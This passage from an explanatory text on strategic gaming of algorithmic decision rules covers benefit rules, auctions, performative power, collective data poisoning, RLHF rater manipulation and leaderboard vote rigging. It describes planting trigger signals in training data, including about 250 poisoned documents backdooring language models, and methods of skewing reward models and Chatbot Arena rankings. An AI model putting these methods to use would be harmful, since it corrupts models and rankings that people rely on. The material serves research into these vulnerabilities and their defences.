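| Fitted to honest reports | 1 | €200 | €141 | €300 |
| Retrained until stable | 0.68 | €136 | €56 | €222 |
| Committed | 0.59 | €118 | €54 | €224 |

Once the weight is stable, lowering it slightly makes almost no difference to the error on current reports, but it would give people less reason to exaggerate, which would make their reports better evidence of need. Retraining does not account for this improvement in the reports, as happened when the school stopped at 70 books. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed models of this kind and likewise advised making the rule flatter than the data seem to justify.

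Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes self-restraint. Once the office uses that weight, people exaggerate less, and a weight of 0.74 fits the new reports best. An analyst who sees only those reports will recommend raising the weight, and following that advice restarts the cycle.

Commitment gains little here because retraining converges. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, with numbers chosen to make gaming harmful, retraining never converged. Once people responded, the first rule had a squared error of 4,198, the second 1,491 and the third 4,215, and the pattern continued. Each rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The committed rule had an error of 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, the retrained rule ended up worse than the original.

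Commitment does require an estimate of how easily people can fake each input. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, the designer overestimated the difficulty of faking by a factor of two and ignored the links between behaviours. The error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 with correct estimates and 3,961 for the standard rule. Two rounds of retraining reduced it to 2.5. It can therefore make sense to start with a committed rule based on rough estimates and retrain from there.

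Dropping the inputs that are easiest to fake is a cruder alternative to the robust method. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors but also among the easiest to manipulate. The robust method can give such an input a smaller weight, which predicted better in the team's simulations than leaving it out.

### Does hiding the rule help?

In the Kenyan experiment, showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the robust rule and publishing it limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. When the rule was hidden, people had to guess what the app rewarded, and only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4 per cent when the app displayed the rule.

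Each of these challenges lasted only a week, but real rules stay in use for years, and a hidden rule can fail suddenly with no warning in the data. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

In Colombia, the jump at 47 appeared only after officials had the formula, which is evidence that secrecy had been preventing that kind of cheating. But secrecy hadn't prevented all strategic behaviour, since municipalities had carried out more interviews before elections, when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. The officials who later exploited the formula also ran the system, so keeping the formula from the public would not have stopped them.

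Secrecy also conflicts with people's right to know how an organisation judges them. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. The Kenyan figures suggest that a designer can meet such a requirement with a moderate loss of performance.

### What stricter rules cost honest applicants

Smitha Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the money or effort that deserving people must spend to be accepted. In the earlier school example, children from homes with at least 60 books do well, a book costs €10, and families will buy up to 20. The next table shows how much each kind of family spends on average on books nobody reads.

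| Threshold | Wrong decisions | Spending per qualified family | Spending per unqualified family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | €0 | €33 |
| 70 | 10% | €12.50 | €25 |
| 80 | 0% | €50 | €0 |

Average spending across all families is €20 at every threshold, so a stricter rule here only moves the waste from families who shouldn't get in to families who should. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a general version of this problem. If a designer assumes that everyone is perfectly informed and rational, the performatively optimal rule has the highest social burden of any rule that is optimal under a broad class of assumptions about behaviour.

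A designer can include the burden on qualified families in the goal that the rule optimizes. If the school counts each wrong decision as a loss of €100 and adds what qualified families spend, the total per family is €20 at a threshold of 60, €15 at 70 and €20 at 80. The best threshold is then 70, although it leads to more wrong decisions than 80.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some families have to travel to buy books, so each book costs them €20 and they will buy at most ten. At a threshold of 80, those with 60 to 70 books give up, and the school rejects their children even though the children would do well. Designing a rule on the assumption that everybody games it harms people who can't, like the honest claimant in the benefit example who needs €300 and gets about €224.

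Asking for more proof can have a similar effect. When some US Social Security offices closed, people lost help with disability applications. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 per cent, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16 per cent. So the extra difficulty kept out many people who would have qualified. The closures were not meant to stop gaming, but extra checks would also make applying harder.

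### Performative power

The school and the benefits office can impose these costs because people have nowhere else to go. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of such influence in 2022, called performative power. It is the largest average change that an organisation could cause in people's data by changing its rule:

$$P = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big)$$

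Here $n$ is the number of people, $f$ is any change the organisation could make, $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, and $z_i^{f}$ is what their data would be after that change. The investigator chooses the distance measure $d$. In the earlier loan example, suppose the bank uses its stable model, $\theta = 0.133$, and could set $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. At $\theta = 0.5$, the share who repay would rise from 63.3 to 72.5 per cent among applicants with good records and fall from 36.7 to 27.5 per cent among those with poor records. If the distance is 1 for a changed outcome and 0 otherwise, the bank's performative power is 0.09.

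Competition reduces this power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, because people are willing to go to as much trouble to change their features as the service is worth to them. Two firms with identical services have no power. A firm that can make different predictions for different people has more power than one that can't.

Measuring how a rule changes people's behavior takes the same methods as measuring gaming. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured the power of search engines to influence what people click. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and the team compared clicks across tens of thousands of searches. The top result lost a large share of its clicks when the extension moved it down. Juan Perdomo and colleagues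 looked for an effect of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout. If the warnings worked, students with a high predicted risk would get help and graduate more often than predicted. The warnings may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the team couldn't rule out that they had no effect.

An organisation's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering. With zero power, it can lower its loss only by predicting current data better, much as a small firm has to accept the market price. With more power, it can also lower its loss by steering, as the bank did with its optimal model, which changed who repaid.

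A designer can separate steering from better prediction by giving the new model to a random part of the population and leaving the rest with the old one. The new model's loss on the old model's group measures how well it predicts people it hasn't influenced. If its loss is lower on its own group, the difference is due to steering. This works only if the groups don't affect each other, which would be hard to arrange when they compete for the same places or vote in the same election.

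## Groups that game the data a rule is trained on

A claimant who exaggerates to a benefits office gets more money this year. The false report also enters the records the office uses to fit next year's rule, but one claimant among thousands can't change that rule, so nobody in the earlier example had a reason to try. A firm that bids in millions of auctions can change a rule trained on its data, and so can a group of people who agree on what to report.

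Altering the training data changes the rule for everyone it is later applied to, whereas lying to a finished rule changes only the liar's own input. Altering the data works only if the designer trains on the altered version, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users often have no control over this. It proposes that users instead pool their queries and attack the finished model through a substitute model, as black-box attackers do.

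The searches for profitable lies in earlier sections all hold the rule fixed. A rule can show zero regret in every one of them and still reward people for lies that make the next version of the rule better for them.

### Bids that set tomorrow's reserve price

*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two markets. On eBay, the platform observes many auctions for similar items, but most buyers take part in only a few, so they have little reason to care about later prices. In online advertising, a few firms bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. Such a firm can accept a small loss now to get a better rule later.

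Suppose the seller runs second-price auctions and sets a reserve price, a minimum price for one firm. The firm values an advertising slot at €10 in half of the auctions and €4 in the rest. A rival bids €2 nine times out of ten and €9 otherwise. On day 1 there is no reserve price. That night, the seller treats the firm's bids as its true values and picks the reserve price that would earn the most from the firm alone.

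If the firm bids honestly on day 1, a price of €4 would always sell and earn €4, while a price of €10 would sell half the time and earn €5 on average, so the seller chooses €10. If the firm instead bids €7 whenever its value is €10, a price of €7 seems to earn only €3.50 on average, so the seller chooses €4. The firm bids honestly on day 2 in both cases.

| Bids on day 1 | Average utility on day 1 | Reserve price on day 2 | Average utility on day 2 | Total |
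|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 and €4 (honest) | €4.55 | €10 | €0 | €4.55 |
| €7 and €4 | €4.50 | €4 | €2.75 | €7.25 |

Each day's auction is strategyproof on its own, but the firm still profits by lying on day 1. The lie costs it 5 cents per auction that day, because it loses some slots to the rival's bid of €9, but earns it €2.75 per auction on day 2. If the seller refits the price every night, the firm has to keep bidding €7, which earns it €2.70 per auction instead of nothing.

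Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, worked out how a bidder should behave when this goes on indefinitely. Their strategy includes bidding too much for slots of low value. If values are uniform from 0 to 1, honest bids lead to a reserve price of 0.5. The strategic bidder keeps bidding honestly above 0.5, but for a lower value $v$ bids

$$\frac{0.25}{1-v}$$

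With these bids, every reserve price from 0.25 to 0.5 appears to earn the seller the same amount, and a seller who picks the lowest will accept every bid. The bidder then loses money on the slots it values least, since a slot worth 0.1 to it costs at least 0.25, but it pays less for many others. By the paper's formulas, against one honest rival with the same range of values, the bidder's average utility rises from 0.083 to 0.132. The seller's revenue from this bidder stays at 0.208.

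The strategy is fragile because the seller is indifferent among those prices. A slight change in the bids would make the lowest price strictly best for the seller, but a slight change in the other direction could be expensive for the bidder. In one of Nedelec and colleagues' numerical examples, an arbitrarily small change raised the lowest value at which the bidder could win from 0.18 to 0.58 and cut the bidder's utility from 0.14 to 0.09.

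A seller can remove the incentive to manipulate by setting each bidder's reserve price from other people's bids, for the same reason that a menu is strategyproof if the bidder can't influence it. This works well when there are many similar bidders, but badly in a market with a few large firms that want different things, where the incentive is strongest.

Reusche and Della Penna (2021) tried an extreme form of refitting in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*. They trained RegretNet on a single set of bids and then used the resulting auction on those same bids. With five bidders and three items, one bidder could gain up to 0.337 by lying. Reusche and Della Penna then added random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each result. If a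 bid hardly affects the trained auction, a bidder can't gain much by changing the auction with a false bid.

A moderate amount of noise cut the largest gain to 0.151 and the lowest revenue from 1.99 to 1.71. Nearly twice as much noise cut revenue to 1.19, while the largest gain rose again to 0.198. These are preliminary results from a test in which every value was either 0 or 1. The protection also weakens for groups, because the limit on what a group can change grows with its size.

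### Planting a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups that try to change a classifier. A platform trains the classifier on people's records, each with features and a label. A share $\alpha$ of the people agree to add the same signal to their features, such as an unusual character in a CV, and to attach the same target label. The group's success $S$ is the share of people who get the target label from the trained classifier when they add the signal.

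Let $\xi$ be the share of unaltered records that already contain the signal. Among those records, let $\Delta$ be the largest lead that any other label has over the target. The classifier may be imperfect, and $\eta$ limits how far the label probabilities it acts on can be from those in the data. Then

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\eta)\Delta+\eta}{1-2\eta}\cdot\xi$$

For a perfect classifier $\eta$ is zero, and since $\Delta$ is at most 1, success is at least $1-\xi(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. To prove this simpler bound directly, we use the fact that a perfect classifier gives each set of features its most common label. The group can lose at a particular set of features only if there are at least as many unaltered records there as group records. Unaltered records with the signal make up a share $(1-\alpha)\xi$ of the data, so the group records that lose make up at most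 that share. Dividing by the group's total share $\alpha$ shows that the group loses on at most a fraction $\xi(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ of its records.

If one record in 1,000 contains the signal naturally, a group with 1 per cent of the data is guaranteed at least 90 per cent success, while a group with 0.1 per cent is guaranteed almost none. If only one record in 100,000 contains the signal, the smaller group is guaranteed 99 per cent success. The group competes only with the few other records that share its signal, whereas a coalition in an ordinary election has to overcome a lead built from everybody's ballots.

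When members can't choose their own labels, as is often the case, only those who already have the target label can help, by adding the signal to their features. If the chance of the target label is at least 10 per cent whatever a record's features, the signal has to be about nine times rarer than it would if members could choose their labels, for the same guarantee.

Hardt and colleagues tested both versions on 29,783 freelancers' CVs, using a language model that predicts which of ten computing skills each person has. The signal was a small dash after every twentieth word. The group reliably controlled the prediction with well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs, when it could also change labels. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10 per cent of the CVs with the target skill, or 1 to 5 per cent of the data, depending on the skill. Even then, it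 could reliably get the skill onto the list of predictions but not into first place.

The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, but longer training made the group more successful. A better-fitted classifier is easier to manipulate this way because it learns the planted pattern along with the real ones, so better accuracy on ordinary data doesn't protect against this.

Later experiments on large language models suggest that the number of planted examples can matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The bound is consistent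 with this result, because a signal that never occurs naturally has $\xi = 0$, so any share suffices. But the bound assumes unlimited data, so it can't predict how many examples it takes to manipulate a real model. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives tighter bounds that also cover limited data.

Groups may have aims most people would find harmless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding one song to randomly chosen playlists made an industrial-scale recommender suggest that song more often, while its other recommendations barely changed. Little-known artists could use this method to find listeners, although a record company could presumably use it too.

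### Who gains, and who joins

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner relate a group's success $S$ to its members' income. Suppose a platform promotes everyone to whom its classifier gives the target label, promotion raises a person's income by $\beta$, and the signal has no other effect on income. Members then gain at least $S\beta$ on average. If promotion is worth €40 a month and success is 90 per cent, the average gain is at least €36 a month. The group can gain little if the platform has low performative power.

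People outside the group may share the benefit without the effort. Hardt and colleagues suppose that membership costs $c$ and that outsiders get a fraction $\gamma$ of what members get. Joining is then worthwhile only if success is above $c/(1-\gamma)$, with costs and benefits on the same scale. If complete success is worth €100, membership costs €20 and outsiders get 60 per cent of the benefit, nobody gains by joining until success reaches 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent everyone gains by joining, so the main difficulty is paying people to join before then. A wealthy sponsor could pay them, so it is risky to assume that a group's members share a grievance.

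### Several groups at once

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups, each with its own character and target skill. In one pairing, each group succeeded nearly every time when it acted alone, but success could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted. Neither character occurred in the ordinary CVs, and the software that converts text into numbers gave both the same code, so the classifier received one signal with two contradictory labels.

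When the two characters occasionally appeared in ordinary CVs, the second group did no such damage and sometimes helped. So the advice to choose the rarest possible signal, derived from the bound for a single group, can fail when another group follows it too.

Poor coordination within a group has a similar effect. In *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. Enough mistakes reduced success from nearly 100 per cent to just under 60. A group with 0.25 per cent of the data and a 10 per cent error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40 per cent error rate. The paper also gives a bound on a group's success when there is a second group, which can be a rival or just the members who misunderstood. For a perfect classifier, the bound subtracts an extra term, the product of three quantities: the size of the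 second group relative to the first, the share of its records that contain the first group's signal, and how far another label leads among those records.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Suppose four groups each hold 3 per cent of the data. If they plant the same label on the same signal, their guarantee is roughly that of one group with 12 per cent. If their signals don't overlap, each has the guarantee of a group with 3 per cent. If they plant different labels on the same signal, none has a guarantee.

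In simulations with four groups that together held 40 per cent of 500,000 records, the average guaranteed success was 0.97 when groups of similar size agreed on a label and close to zero when they all chose different labels. These figures are lower bounds, so a group without a guarantee may still succeed. Battiloro and colleagues also trained classifiers on altered census data, and success met or exceeded the bound in all 30 configurations for each of two types of model. In about a third of the configurations, however, the bound was too low to guarantee anything.

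### Preference data as a learned vote

Companies often train chatbots on the choices of raters, who see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(u_a-u_b)$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

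Raters differ in ways the model isn't told about, such as their politics or how much they already know. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard method combines these hidden differences by ranking the answers according to Borda count. An and Du note that this happens even when designers intend to take no position on how to weigh people's preferences.

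The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose the data contain every pair equally often. If the model can give each answer any score, the slope of its loss is zero when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma(u_a-u_b) = \sum_b p_{ab}$$

The right-hand side adds up the share of raters who prefer $a$ to each other answer, which equals $a$'s Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is the total that the model predicts. For fixed scores, this total is the same increasing function of $u_a$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Designers often add a penalty on very large scores, but this doesn't change the order.

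Borda's rule can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose three raters rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Most prefer a to b, but b gets 7 points and a gets 6, so the reward model scores b higher. If c were not in the data, a would win by three votes to two. The company can therefore change which answer the chatbot learns to give by choosing which answers to show raters.

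Raters can falsely rank a strong rival low, as voters do in elections. If the voters in the Borda example were raters comparing every pair of answers, the third could put a first by falsely marking c and d as better than b. Suppose that in a large data set b's average win rate is two percentage points above a's. If a group of raters who truly rank a first and b second all lie in this way, they can reverse the order if they make up just over 3 per cent of all raters.

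In practice, most answers appear only once or twice in a reward model's training data, and the model generalises from their wording, so the exact Borda result may not hold. Paid raters may also not care what the chatbot says to other people. Users who rate answers on a subject they feel strongly about, or organisations that can recruit raters, have a stronger incentive to game the ratings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range shows the company that raters disagree, but raters still have a reason to exaggerate.

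Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof and that a single strategic rater can cause an arbitrarily large loss of social welfare. But any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best possible chatbot, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 20 raters, such a method can't guarantee more than 5 per cent of the achievable welfare.

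Their own method fits a separate reward model to each rater, takes the median of each parameter across raters, and makes a cautious allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. Like the median rule for placing a library, it limits how far one extreme report can shift the result. It is only approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best result only if the data cover the relevant answers well and the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. It also needs enough comparisons from each rater to fit a model, but many data sets contain only a few per person.

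Payments can also remove the incentive to misreport preferences, as they do in auctions. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), Haoran Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism so that each group does best by reporting its preferences honestly. This could suit firms that share the cost of a model, but a company seems unlikely to charge members of the public for their opinions.

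### Leaderboards and Community Notes

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, uses almost the same formula as a reward model. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The site then fits a score to each chatbot from all the votes. Companies that make chatbots benefit from a high rank, so they and their supporters have a reason to vote insincerely.

The leading scores are often close together. On the site's scale, a five-point lead means one chatbot should beat the other 50.7 per cent of the time. A chatbot that has won half of 10,000 votes would reach that share with about 150 extra wins. Jenny Huang and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change which chatbot came first.

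*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an organised group would need roughly a thousand votes to change a chatbot's rank. Hiding the chatbots' names gave little protection, because a classifier could tell which one had written an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Rui Min and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of votes to hundreds. Only about 1 per cent of contests involved any particular chatbot, but votes between two others can also change its rank because all the scores are fitted together.

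Both teams worked with offline copies of the leaderboard, so their figures don't account for votes that the live site's defences would have blocked. The site already limited how often people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. Its developers worked with Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on further measures, including logins and tests to show that a voter is human. These measures make each false vote more expensive, which is probably the right aim, since a thousand votes from real people will affect the scores however they are fitted.

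Community Notes, on the social network X, fits its scores differently. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues describe the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the user's and the note's positions on a scale that the computer infers from the ratings, often close to the political left-right spectrum. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score. In the basic version, X shows a note publicly once $i_n$ reaches about 0.40 and enough people have rated it.

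Suppose ratings are 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, $\mu$ is 0.5, $i_u$ is 0, and every user's position is either $-1$ or $+1$. If sixteen users on one side call a note helpful and four on the other call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.8 but its score is 0, because the users' positions fully explain the ratings. If eight users from each side call it helpful, its score is 0.5. A group on one side therefore can't promote a note just by adding votes.

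Blocking a note is easier. If four more users on one side rate the second note unhelpful, its score falls to 0.33 and X doesn't show it, although 16 of the 20 raters found it helpful. The real system estimates all these numbers together and pulls them towards zero, so its scores would differ. In larger simulations, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues also found that 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes that they targeted (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

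X publishes the program and the ratings, so outsiders can run tests like these. Its documentation also describes a check that resembles an adversarial attack. The system adds imaginary raters with extreme positions and measures how far their ratings could move a note's score. The check helps identify notes whose status depends on very few people, but a larger group can still move a score further than it allows for.

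Another safeguard discounts ratings from users whose past ratings too often disagreed with the final decision on a note. This hinders new accounts created to block notes, but it also gives honest users a reason to rate notes the way they expect others to, and the system then learns from those ratings.
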